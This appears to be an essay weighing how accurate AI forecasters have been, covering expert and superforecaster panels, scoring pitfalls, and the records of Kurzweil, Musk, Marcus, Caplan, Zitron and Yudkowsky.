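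AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports much worse results. It collects 11 of the most prominent public predictions about AI and had graded five by September 2026. Only one had come true, that AI would win olympiad gold by 2025. Three of the four misses came from heads of AI companies, including the claim that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Five predictions are too few to estimate anyone's accuracy, and the most prominent ones are probably bolder than the rest. These results are compatible with Todd's rule, since a prediction can miss its deadline and come true a year later.

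Todd also worked out his rule in hindsight, from a period when AI progressed unusually fast, so it might fail if progress slowed. Company leaders have seen models that nobody outside has, which helps them predict what the next model will do but gives them no special knowledge of how many jobs will disappear or what Congress will do. And because the rule is about six-month forecasts, it is of very little use in deciding how to treat ten-year ones.

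### Results from the expert panel

LEAP should eventually provide much better evidence, because it records the same people's answers about many aspects of AI before the outcomes are known. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the general public. Not all of the experts build AI. Of the 277 who answered the second survey, 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 worked at policy think tanks, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

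In one of the clearest early results, experts underestimated AI progress on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. In a late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast.

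A reader objected that this benchmark had only 15 hard problems at the time. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while the four best earlier models had each solved one. Earlier models had solved three between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before. The worry is reasonable, because a model that could solve 14% of such problems in the long run would still get at least five out of 15 right about 5% of the time, and that chance rises when companies test several models and count the best. But Todd's figure of 53% would be eight out of 15, which a 14% model would reach by luck less than once in 1,000 tries.

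Forecasters also underestimated the time horizon. In a survey from April 20 to May 11, 2026, experts expected the longest time horizon at the end of the year to be 3.4 hours. Superforecasters were no more cautious this time, expecting 3.5 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours (FRI, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

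The superforecasters had also changed their minds more than the experts. FRI asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, with electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap by about half. Superforecasters now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while experts expect it by 2030.

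This is evidence that one forecasting habit transfers to AI. People who forecast politics well tend to revise their estimates when news arrives, and this seems to have helped the superforecasters recover from their poor start. The evidence also counts against the idea that specialists always expect more from their own technology than generalists do. But LEAP's superforecasters and experts are not all the same people who took part in 2022, so we can't be sure how much any individual changed.

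Superforecasters also did relatively well on a question about their own work. LEAP asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) gives the median answers as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. FRI announced a tie in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A tie doesn't strictly resolve the question, but the superforecasters' date looks closest.

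Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, says that beating the benchmark would not mean much, because its human forecasts date from 2024 and many of its questions concern weather, sports or finance, where AI systems benefit from quick access to data. Some of the superforecasters who gave early dates made the same point. These limitations affect how well the benchmark measures AI's forecasting ability, but they don't make the superforecasters' prediction about the benchmark less accurate. Robert de Neufville, who writes the newsletter Telling the Future and works with an AI forecasting company, thought in 2025 that AI could not match the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville says AI is now close.

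### Test scores and real-world effects

One objection to these results is that benchmarks are not what most people care about. An AI system can pass a law exam without being able to do a lawyer's job. If superforecasters were wrong about exams but right about jobs, their caution would look much more sensible.

One survey covered both, collecting forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people in late 2024 and early 2025. Most of them followed the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as fairly junior and reports that half expected machines to be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

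| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard math) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted most benchmark results well, so the errors of the 2022 tournament were not inevitable. Many had some help because they answered after OpenAI announced a model that scored 24% on FrontierMath. They did worse on revenue, which they underestimated by almost half, and on public concern, which they overestimated threefold. Epoch AI suggests that they had less good data to extrapolate from for real-world effects than for benchmarks.

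A popular view, which Epoch AI quotes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, is that models become more impressive as fast as optimists expect but more useful only as fast as pessimists expect. The main evidence against it is revenue, which was much higher than even these optimists had predicted. The lack of a large effect on economic growth or employment by 2026 supports it. Todd and most other forecasters expected this, so people who were too cautious about benchmarks have not been too cautious about everything.

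The 2022 tournament also included some forecasts of spending, which is neither a test score nor a social effect. Experts put the cost of the largest AI training runs at $60 million, the same as Epoch AI's estimate, while superforecasters put it at $35 million. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that superforecasters then expected spending to grow by 6% to 11% a year and experts by 6% to 20%, while Epoch AI assumed between 34% and 91%. Both groups had apparently expected the boom to fade almost at once. (The experts here include people from fields other than AI.)

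It is too early to say who has been more accurate about AI's effects on society. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting. Most of the forecasts that have resolved are about improvements in the same few companies' models, so a single slowdown in progress would have made most of them resolve the other way.

### When cautious forecasts fail first

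Checking forecasts before their deadlines favors people who expect fast progress. A forecast that AI will probably not reach a milestone by 2030 fails in 2026 if AI reaches it that year, but a forecast that AI will reach it by 2030 can't fail until 2030.

Suppose a cautious forecaster gives each of ten milestones a 30% chance by 2030, and an optimistic one gives each a 70% chance. Three happen by the end of 2026, one happens later, and six never happen. The better forecaster has the lower Brier score.

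| Checked at the end of | Milestones resolved | Cautious forecaster | Optimistic forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 2030 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The optimist appears far more accurate in 2026, but the cautious forecaster has the better score by 2030, even though neither changed any forecasts.

This problem affects some of the evidence more than the rest. The 2022 forecasts about scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY had fixed dates, so they would have resolved however well AI did. The olympiad question was about the year AI would first win a gold medal, so it resolved in 2025 only because AI won one. Todd's article came out two months before the end of 2026, so he could already count a forecast for that date as too low but not yet as too high. His own revenue forecast was still open.

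Because of this asymmetry, the share of failures among cautious forecasts will probably fall as more deadlines pass. But a forecast of 14% for the end of 2026 is still wrong if AI reaches 53% a year early. To compare both sides fairly, we should choose the questions before looking at the outcomes, and compare scores only after all their deadlines have passed.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

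In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups were equally accurate on the questions that have resolved, so their records so far don't show which estimate is better.

FRI also compared individuals and found that the correlations between their short-run accuracy and their estimates of various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The true correlation between forecasting skill and beliefs about risk is unlikely to be stronger than 0.2 in either direction. This limit assumes that all 169 participants were included, which would give a correlation of zero a margin of error of about 0.15 either way. It also assumes that a score on 38 questions has a reliability of about 0.67, based on the earlier figure of 0.05 for one question. The limit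 would be higher if many of the questions were related.

The most convincing explanation is that people with different forecasts for 2100 mostly had similar forecasts for 2024. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants who were very worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. If a worried person and an unworried one both give an event a 20% chance, they get the same accuracy score when it happens. A hundred more questions like that would show who is good at short-run forecasting, but wouldn't help us decide between the worried and unworried views on extinction.

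Epoch AI's survey similarly found that people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later. Someone who thinks benchmarks measure the wrong thing can expect scores to rise quickly and still think AI is decades away from doing most jobs.

Karger and colleagues suggest a less flattering reason for the long-run disagreement, which is that nobody will check a forecast for 2100 soon, so people can look for evidence that supports what they already believe with little risk of embarrassment. After four months of discussion, neither side had moved the other much. This explanation applies equally to people who were sure that AI was safe, so it does not tell us which side was right.

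General pessimism about catastrophes may also have influenced some forecasts in the 2022 tournament, where participants who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. In the 25-year study described earlier, by contrast, people who expected more countries to build nuclear weapons were no more likely to expect nuclear war. The tournament participants with higher estimates may also have shared a belief that affects all three risks, such as doubt that governments can cooperate.

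FRI also tried judging long-run forecasts by rewarding participants for predicting each other's answers. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Hadshar warns against relying on this result, because superforecasters did better than experts mainly at predicting other superforecasters, whom they may already have known well. The best-scoring fifth of AI experts was also only five people.

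Long-run probabilities can also depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. When FRI asked members of the public for the odds of extinction (such as "one in a million") instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. An FRI employee thought the question format probably affected the tournament's participants less, since they had more experience with probabilities or had already formed views. But even a much smaller effect would matter, because the two groups' estimates differ only eightfold.

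Near-term questions on which the two sides disagree would be much more informative. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group at 0.12%. The institute asked them to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

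The original tournament has one question of this kind, about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts gave it 9%. If he does say so, the result will favor the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is hardly any evidence.

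## Did individual skeptics and boosters repeat their earlier record on AI?

Well-known commentators have mostly been as skeptical or optimistic about AI as they were about earlier technologies, but the accuracy of several has changed. Some skeptics who were right about crypto badly underestimated AI, and at least one booster with a poor record elsewhere may turn out to have been right about it. These comparisons depend on judging which earlier predictions came true, and graders have given the same person very different marks.

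### Kurzweil's 86% and 7%

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil claims that 86% of his predictions were accurate. The figure comes from his own grading of 147 predictions about the year 2009. He marked 115 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", which usually means a year or two off:

(115 + 12) / 147 ≈ 86%

The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeated the figure in an article that linked to a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions. In a 2022 review of futurists, Luu graded that list and found an accuracy of 7%. Differences between the Wikipedia list and Kurzweil's own probably explain only part of the gap. Ratings by volunteers working with the researcher Stuart Armstrong fell between the two figures. The volunteers rated about 42% of the predictions for 2009 as true or weakly true, and later rated more than half of those for 2019 as plainly false.

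Scores can differ this much because graders use different rules. Suppose someone made 100 predictions decades ago. Ten were bold and came true on time. Another 20 came true on time but described things that were already happening. Of the rest, 15 came true years late, 15 were partly true or too vague to judge, and 40 were false.

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count everything that was partly or eventually true | 60 / 100 | 60% |
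| Count only what came true on time, and leave out vague predictions | 30 / 85 | 35% |
| Count only what came true on time, and treat vague predictions as wrong | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| As in the row above, but leave out what was already happening | 10 / 80 | 13% |

Each of these rules is defensible, but a generous score for one forecaster can't be compared with a strict score for another. Readers can easily make this mistake when an admirer scored the booster and an opponent scored the skeptic.

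Kurzweil's lifespan forecasts illustrate a strict grader's objections. In 2001, he predicted that within ten years medical progress would add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. He wrote that life expectancy was already rising by almost half a year annually, but Luu puts the increase at 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. By 2016, Kurzweil had moved the date from 2011 to 2029, which was 13 years away instead of the original ten.

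Kurzweil used the same method for AI, assuming that exponential trends would continue. Since 1999 he has said that computers would match human intelligence by 2029, a date that many AI researchers considered far too early. The forecast is still unresolved, but he has not changed the date, and some company leaders now give earlier ones. Someone who ignored Kurzweil on AI in 2022 because of the 7% would have dismissed what may turn out to be his best prediction. His assumption of exponential growth worked poorly for lifespans but much better for computing.

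### Is half right good enough?

Luu took the futurists from a list on Wikipedia to avoid choosing them personally, and all of them had poor records. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, although Dixon was better on the big picture. Luu then added some forecasters remembered as accurate, including the programmer Steve Yegge, who scored 50%, but warned that choosing from memory could introduce bias. The inaccurate forecasters tended to apply a few big ideas to subjects they barely knew, like Tetlock's hedgehogs. The accurate ones mostly had deep knowledge and learned from their mistakes. But Yegge and the early leaders of Microsoft were writing about software, their own industry, so their success is evidence that knowledge helps within a field, not that accuracy carries over to another.

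Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, took a more favorable view of futurists, concluding in a 2022 essay that their track record seemed "fine". He had hired Arb Research, Leech and Yagudin's consultancy, to grade predictions that Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein had made outside their science fiction. Arb judged nearly half of Asimov's and Clarke's unambiguous predictions correct, and about a quarter of Heinlein's. The three writers were predicting decades ahead, often in passing, and did not say how confident they were.

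Getting half of the predictions right would be remarkable if each had looked like a one-in-ten chance, but poor if most were about things already under way. Arb also rated how difficult each prediction was, but only after the outcomes were known, when successful predictions tend to look easy. The gap between Clarke's and Heinlein's scores is probably more reliable than either score, because the same people graded both writers by the same rules. Comparisons between AI skeptics and boosters rarely use the same graders and rules for both.

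### From self-driving cars to AI

Musk has usually predicted that advanced AI is about a year or two away, as he did with self-driving cars. In March 2024, he wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year". At Davos in January 2026, he said that this might happen by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027. His date moved back by 12 to 24 months in the 22 months between the two statements.

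So far, though, Musk's AI dates have missed by less than his robotaxi dates, which were off by years. At the end of 2025, no AI system could do everything a capable person can, but AI had won olympiad gold, and in 2026 it solved a famous open problem in mathematics. No one defined "smarter than any human", but with a definition, Musk might turn out to be wrong by only a year or two. An error that small would be closer to the mild optimism Todd found among company leaders than to Musk's record on cars.

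Less famous enthusiasts have overestimated AI too. *2025 in AI predictions* collects dated forecasts and marks each as true or false. One forecast was that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, by the end of 2025, but the best score was 37.2%.

Rodney Brooks's record is unusually easy to check because he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel on January 1, 2018, and has graded it in public every January since. His date for robotaxis looks far too late, but he was closer on chatbots. He expected no lab to demonstrate a conversational agent that kept track of long-term context and avoided repetitive patterns before 2023, and no company to deploy one before 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and such systems were in wide use by 2025. Brooks also predicted that dexterous robot hands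 would not be generally available before 2030, and that prediction is still open.

Brooks sometimes grades his own predictions generously. In 2018, he predicted that a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He later credited himself with a correct prediction, citing the rise of large language models. But those models are a form of deep learning, so a stricter grader would have marked the prediction as wrong or still open. Brooks published the original wording, so anyone can regrade it.

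Gary Marcus has made much the same argument about cars and language models. In their 2019 book *Rebooting AI*, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that systems trained on large amounts of data are unreliable in unusual situations, including on the road. The missed self-driving deadlines supported their argument. In March 2022, Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. The surprise result on the MATH benchmark came three months later, and models have improved enormously since then. Marcus has defended the essay by saying it was about problems such as made-up facts, which larger models have reduced but not eliminated.

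The accuracy of forecasts about self-driving cars depended on rare errors, so Marcus's self-driving record is relevant to his claims about AI's reliability. That record was a poor guide to how quickly test scores would rise. He could therefore be right that chatbots would keep inventing facts but wrong about how much else they would learn to do.

In March 2024, Marcus predicted that the year would bring no GPT-5 or a disappointing one, no robust solution to models making up facts, and only modest profits. He later judged that these predictions had held up. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, so he was literally right about that. But anyone who took his prediction to mean that progress would stall in 2024 was misled. That December, OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored about 25% on FrontierMath, where earlier models had scored about 2%.

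A bet can make such claims more precise, but the odds matter. At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, agreed on ten difficult tasks, such as writing a Pulitzer-caliber book. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000. At those odds, the chance of AI succeeding at which neither side has the advantage is

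20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 91%

Brundage's side of the bet is good only if AI's chance of doing eight of the tasks is higher than that. Marcus's side is good even if he thinks the chance is 90%. The bet is therefore strong evidence that Brundage was confident AI would succeed, but hardly any evidence that Marcus was confident it would fail.

### An unbeaten bettor

Bryan Caplan, the economist who thought Tetlock had underestimated experts, had won more than 20 public bets and lost none when he made a bet about AI in January 2023. ChatGPT had just earned a D on one of his economics exams. He bet Matthew Barnett, who researches AI progress, that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his exams by January 2029. About two months later, GPT-4 got an A on the same exam. Caplan wrote that AI enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades but were right about GPT-4.

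Luu had scored Caplan's earlier predictions at 100%, but noted that Caplan mostly made very conservative predictions and took the other side of other people's bad bets. Someone with a 95% chance of winning each bet has a 36% chance of winning 20 in a row, so a perfect record does not require unusual foresight. Finding people who will take the losing side is a skill, but it depends on those people being too excited. Caplan used the same approach for AI, but the excited person he bet against was right.

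He publicly changed his mind within weeks of seeing the result, almost six years before the deadline. Anyone deciding how much to trust his next AI forecast should probably give some weight to that as well as to the bet, which he now looks almost certain to lose.

### From crypto to AI

In his 2017 book, *Attack of the 50 Foot Blockchain*, David Gerard mocked Bitcoin's promoters and doubted that businesses had much use for blockchains. Fraud at large crypto companies and a shortage of ordinary users later supported much of his criticism. In June 2023, Gerard and Amy Castor called AI "the same grift" as crypto, often the work of the same people, and concluded that "it turns out AI sucks too".

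Some of their criticisms of AI were accurate. They described lawyers whose filings cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented, and they explained that a widely reported story about a military drone killing its operator in a simulation was fiction. They also acknowledged that AI-written code frequently worked. But they called ChatGPT scaled-up autocomplete, said AI systems were still "at the extremely unreliable chatbot level", and saw no reason to think that more data would make such a system think like a person. This was a harsh but defensible description of AI in 2023, though it was badly wrong about what the systems would be able to do over the next three years.

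A reader pointed out the weak point in a comment under the article at the time, agreeing that AI was overhyped but saying that, unlike blockchain, it worked and did useful things, including computer vision in the reader's own job. Castor and Gerard had learned from crypto to ask who was making money and whether the public was being misled. Those questions were relevant to AI too, but the answers could not show how good the models would become.

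The same article names investors who had moved from crypto to AI, including the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Sequoia had invested about $214 million in FTX and published an admiring profile of its founder, then wrote off the whole investment in November 2022. It had also invested in OpenAI in 2021, when the company was worth a small fraction of its later value. Someone judging Sequoia by its record on crypto would have expected its AI investments to fail too.

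Investors' records need to be scored differently, however, because an investor can back a company without predicting that it will probably succeed. A firm that puts equal amounts into ten companies and loses everything on nine still makes money if the tenth returns more than ten times the amount invested in it. Sequoia's loss on FTX is therefore weak evidence of poor judgment, and its gain on OpenAI is only one success. The FTX investment is better evidence of how carefully Sequoia checked a company's accounts.

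### How Luu graded Ed Zitron

Ed Zitron is the best-documented case of a skeptic turning his attention to AI. He had criticized NFTs and warned about FTX, though he admits the FTX warning was not as clear as he wished. In its introduction to *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (Bateman and Zitron, 2025), the Carnegie Endowment credits him with being among the first to call AI a bubble.

For *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without requesting right or wrong ones, and then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. Luu removed predictions that ChatGPT had misread, that no event could refute, or that were almost bound to come true. For example, Luu left out Zitron's prediction that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, because almost any company that is losing money will do one or the other. OpenAI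 raised the money, but a Reddit user had counted the prediction as a miss because the company did not collapse within 12 to 24 months.

Removing near-certainties matters because they can give a poor forecaster a good score. Suppose a commentator makes 20 predictions about uncertain outcomes with complete confidence and gets ten wrong. The Brier score is 0.50, twice as bad as answering 50% every time. If the commentator adds 80 statements that were bound to come true, the score improves to 0.10 even though their judgment is no better.

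The Argument's April 2026 article *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* quotes one of Zitron's main wrong predictions, his claim from summer 2024 that generative AI could not do much more than it was already doing. *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces two others from Luu's list, about when the AI bubble would pop and how much the coding company Cursor would sell for.

| Zitron's claim | What happened |
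|---|---|
| Generative AI is peaking and is not getting much more efficient (2024) | Models improved faster in the next two years than in the previous two, and the price of GPT-4's level of ability fell to about a thousandth |
| Meta is dying, and Google and Microsoft don't know how to grow (2024) | In 2025, revenue rose 22% at Meta, 15% at Google's parent and 17% at Microsoft |
| It is absurd to expect 500 million Gemini users by the end of 2025 | Gemini had 750 million |
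| Cursor will sell cheaply, and $10 billion is not plausible | It sold for $60 billion in 2026 |
| The AI bubble will pop no later than the second quarter of 2026 | Zitron wrote in November 2026 that it had yet to burst |

Zitron's prediction about Cursor already looked doubtful before the sale. In March, Fortune (2026) described Cursor as a $29.3 billion company and reported that 67% of the Fortune 500 used its product. His prediction was about Cursor's price, so it could be wrong even if Cursor was not worth that much, since buyers overpay in bubbles.

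Luu also criticizes Zitron's confidence. Zitron said that whoever set the Gemini target should be fired, and called an OpenAI forecast so egregious that he was surprised it was not a financial crime. Luu takes some of these statements to imply a confidence of 99.9999% or more. Under the log score, one miss at that level carries the same penalty as about 20 answers of 50%. This reading may be unfair, because people exaggerate when they are angry. If Zitron really meant 99%, the penalty for a miss would equal that of about seven such answers, so repeated misses would still produce a poor score.

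Luu thinks the review almost certainly contains errors, and says that a team of people rating the predictions independently would do better. Luu first took one prediction to be about GPT-5 when it was probably about GPT-4.5, and fixed the mistake after a reader's correction. ChatGPT may also be more likely to list predictions that people have discussed online, and a confident prediction that failed gets more discussion than a dull one that came true. So the review is convincing evidence that Zitron made several serious errors, but it does not establish what share of his predictions fail.

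### Is a skeptic wrong or just early?

Zitron (2026), in *Premium*, answers this kind of criticism in general terms. He complains that anyone who calls a bubble early is told that "being early is the same thing as being wrong". He still thinks AI's returns and capabilities have been overstated and that the bubble is well on its way to bursting.

This defense doesn't work for claims about capability. Someone who said in 2024 that models had stopped improving was wrong, not early, because the models then improved, and no later event can change that. IT Brew's *Ed Zitron on AI bubbles, government subsidies, and more* quotes Zitron as saying that models can do basically the same things as a year before, though they might be better at coding. He dismisses benchmarks because companies train models to pass them. There is some truth in that, but nobody could train a model on the answer to a math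 problem that no one had solved.

For financial claims, the defense is more reasonable. A bubble can grow for years after somebody correctly identifies it, as Dean Baker's early warnings about technology stocks suggest. But following a warning that comes too early can still be costly. If share prices have doubled since the warning, they have to fall by half before an investor who sold at the time comes out even, or by two-thirds if they have tripled.

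A warning with no date can never fail. Suppose that AI shares have a 10% chance of crashing in any given year, whatever the state of the technology. Someone who keeps predicting a crash for ten years has a 65% chance of seeing one. Luu noticed that Zitron made fewer dated predictions after writing that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time". Zitron proposed instead to state what would count as the bubble popping. That is better than using "bubble" loosely, but without a deadline nobody can count the prediction as wrong.

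Some of Zitron's financial claims are still open and deserve to be taken seriously. In *The Rot-Bomb Bubble*, published on December 1, Zitron (2026) argues that the largest technology companies have come to depend on whether OpenAI and Anthropic can pay their bills. He counts about $4.6 trillion in obligations across the industry. Anthropic's filing for its share sale lists more than $895 billion in commitments, including more than $435 billion that the company can't cancel. OpenAI accounts for more than $718 billion of the future revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle expect from signed contracts.

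Both skeptics and boosters can cite OpenAI's recent results. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Zitron calculates that Microsoft earned about $10 billion from OpenAI in the same quarter. If both figures are right, this one supplier earned about as much from OpenAI as OpenAI did from all its customers. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

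Whether OpenAI can meet its $718 billion in commitments depends almost entirely on revenue growth. At $50 billion a year, it would need more than 14 years of revenue to cover them, even if it spent nothing on anything else. If revenue started at $50 billion and doubled every year, it would need less than four. A skeptic who expects growth to stop and a booster who expects it to continue can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same contracts.

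Zitron has underestimated growth before. In 2025, when Anthropic had $4 billion in annualized revenue, he stressed in *Anthropic and OpenAI Have Begun The Subprime AI Crisis* that the company expected to lose $3 billion that year, and he called its models "utterly unprofitable". By April 2026, Anthropic was reporting revenue of $2.3 billion to $2.5 billion a month, about seven times the 2025 rate. According to The Argument, Zitron responded by suggesting that the company was lying or that Silicon Valley was suffering from a psychosis.

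According to The Argument, this change weakened a case that had once been plausible. In 2024, Zitron argued that businesses were not using AI much and that it would have to improve a lot to become profitable. It did improve, businesses began paying for it, and in 2026 he relied much more on accusations of fraud. The article says a better argument was available. Epoch AI found that OpenAI made money from running GPT-5, but not enough to recover the cost of developing it before a newer model replaced it. A company in that position could fail even if it reports its revenue honestly and its models keep improving.

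Others have made the financial case more carefully. A commenter whom Tsai quotes expects OpenAI and Anthropic to fall short of the revenue they need because heavy users will switch to cheaper models that anyone can download and run. If that happens, Zitron would deserve credit for predicting that the companies could not pay for their commitments, but not for his prediction about capability, since the shortfall would be partly due to AI becoming cheap and widely available.

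### Who kept the lean, and who kept the accuracy?

The table compares the eight cases. For open predictions, it gives the position in early December 2026.

| Forecaster | Earlier subject | AI so far | Same lean? | Same accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Far too optimistic about lifespans | Date of 2029 open and now plausible | Yes, booster | Probably better |
| Musk | Missed self-driving dates by years | Missed 2025, later dates open | Yes, booster | Somewhat better |
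| Sequoia | Lost its whole stake in FTX | Large gain on OpenAI | Yes, booster | Better |
| Brooks | Right about delays to self-driving cars, too slow on robotaxis | Close on chatbots, robot hands open | Yes, cautious | Roughly the same |
| Marcus | Right about delays to self-driving cars | Right about made-up facts, wrong about the pace of progress | Yes, skeptic | Mixed |
| Caplan | Won every settled bet | Almost certain to lose the exam bet | Yes, bets against big change | Worse |
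| Castor and Gerard | Right about fraud and the shortage of users | Wrong about capability | Yes, skeptics | Worse |
| Zitron | Right about NFTs | Wrong about capability and his dated financial calls, bubble open | Yes, skeptic | Worse |

All three boosters did better on AI than on the earlier subject, and three of the five skeptical or cautious forecasters did worse. We would expect this if people stayed as optimistic or skeptical as before and AI advanced faster than most earlier technologies. If AI companies go bankrupt in 2027, the rows for Sequoia and Zitron could both change, although neither would have become a better or worse forecaster.

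These cases were hand-picked, so we can't use them to estimate how often skeptics or boosters repeat their earlier record. Most of these people are well known because they took a strong position and held it, which makes consistent skepticism or optimism look more common than it is. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to start with everyone who made a dated prediction about, say, self-driving cars in 2016, including people who are now forgotten, and then score their later predictions about AI.

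Such a sample would probably include people who changed sides. Nouriel Roubini, who became known for predicting a crash, told the US Senate in 2018 that crypto was "the mother of all scams". He now expects technology to bring a long boom.

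## How much should a past record count in a debate about AI?

A commentator's record on other technologies should usually move our estimate about AI by only a few percentage points. Philosophers call it deference when someone moves an estimate toward another person's because of who holds it. The most detailed public argument about how much deference a forecaster deserves concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He and Nick Bostrom did more than anyone else to develop and spread the worry that advanced AI could wipe out humanity.

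### The case against Yudkowsky's numbers

In spring 2022, Yudkowsky published an essay saying that AI would almost certainly kill everyone. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel replied in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He thought the essay had a large effect on readers partly because of who wrote it, and argued that people should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a lot of time thinking about AI risk.

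Garfinkel based this mainly on three old forecasts. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology, which would let people build things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010", and he expected it to lead to human extinction by default. In 2001, he thought his small team could build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he imagined "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a few programmers with little computing power would have some deep insight and write an AI that could improve its own code and would soon take over the world.

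The nanotechnology forecast failed, and so did the hope of building advanced AI by 2010. The 2008 scenario is harder to score because it has no date. Hanson argued that Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data, and both have been central to progress in AI. But Hanson also praised a project to write down common sense by hand, an approach that now looks like a dead end.

Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky tends to make dramatic predictions with too much confidence. Garfinkel himself put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe this century at a low-to-middling single-digit percentage.

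### Youth, selection and early warnings

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked", and critics in the comments agreed. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was confident he could write a more damaging post about any other central figure in effective altruism. Garfinkel later explained that he had noticed the pattern while reading old papers and mailing lists, and had used the first examples that came to mind. The examples are good evidence that Yudkowsky has made serious mistakes, but not of how often he makes them.

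Habryka also objected that Yudkowsky was barely 20 in 1999, had written much of the nanotechnology essay at about 17, and had since disowned his early work. Garfinkel replied that few people that age start an organization because they expect a technology to kill everyone within about a decade. He also thought the forecast was strikingly similar to the one Yudkowsky was making about AI. That similarity is a good reason to count the earlier forecast, though a person's judgment may well change in 23 years. A MIRI employee suspected that by 2010 or 2014 Yudkowsky expected advanced AI to arrive later than most people who worried about it did, which would not fit a constant habit of expecting disaster soon.

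Another commenter argued that we can't hold a failed extinction forecast against anyone, because nobody would have survived to see it succeed. A reply used the example of a friend who is 99% sure that a device in the room is a bomb with a 50% chance of going off each minute. If nothing has happened after ten minutes, then

odds = 99 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.097, or a 9% chance that it is a bomb

The fact that the listener could not have observed an explosion does not change this calculation. The commenter withdrew the objection.

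The writer Gwern Branwen defended Yudkowsky by pointing to his correct early predictions. Yudkowsky began warning about AI in the 1990s, when almost nobody else took the danger seriously, and many researchers have since moved toward his view. Garfinkel answered with a hypothetical person who said in 2020 that there was a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people would have raised their estimates, but that would not have shown that 50% was sensible. Someone can be early because they saw something others missed, or because they were confident before the evidence justified it.

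Credit for those early ideas is also disputed. One commenter quoted a 1998 mailing-list exchange in which Yudkowsky suggested letting a superintelligent AI choose its own morality. Bostrom replied that an AI could be highly intelligent without wanting to act morally, an idea that is now a standard part of the case for AI risk.

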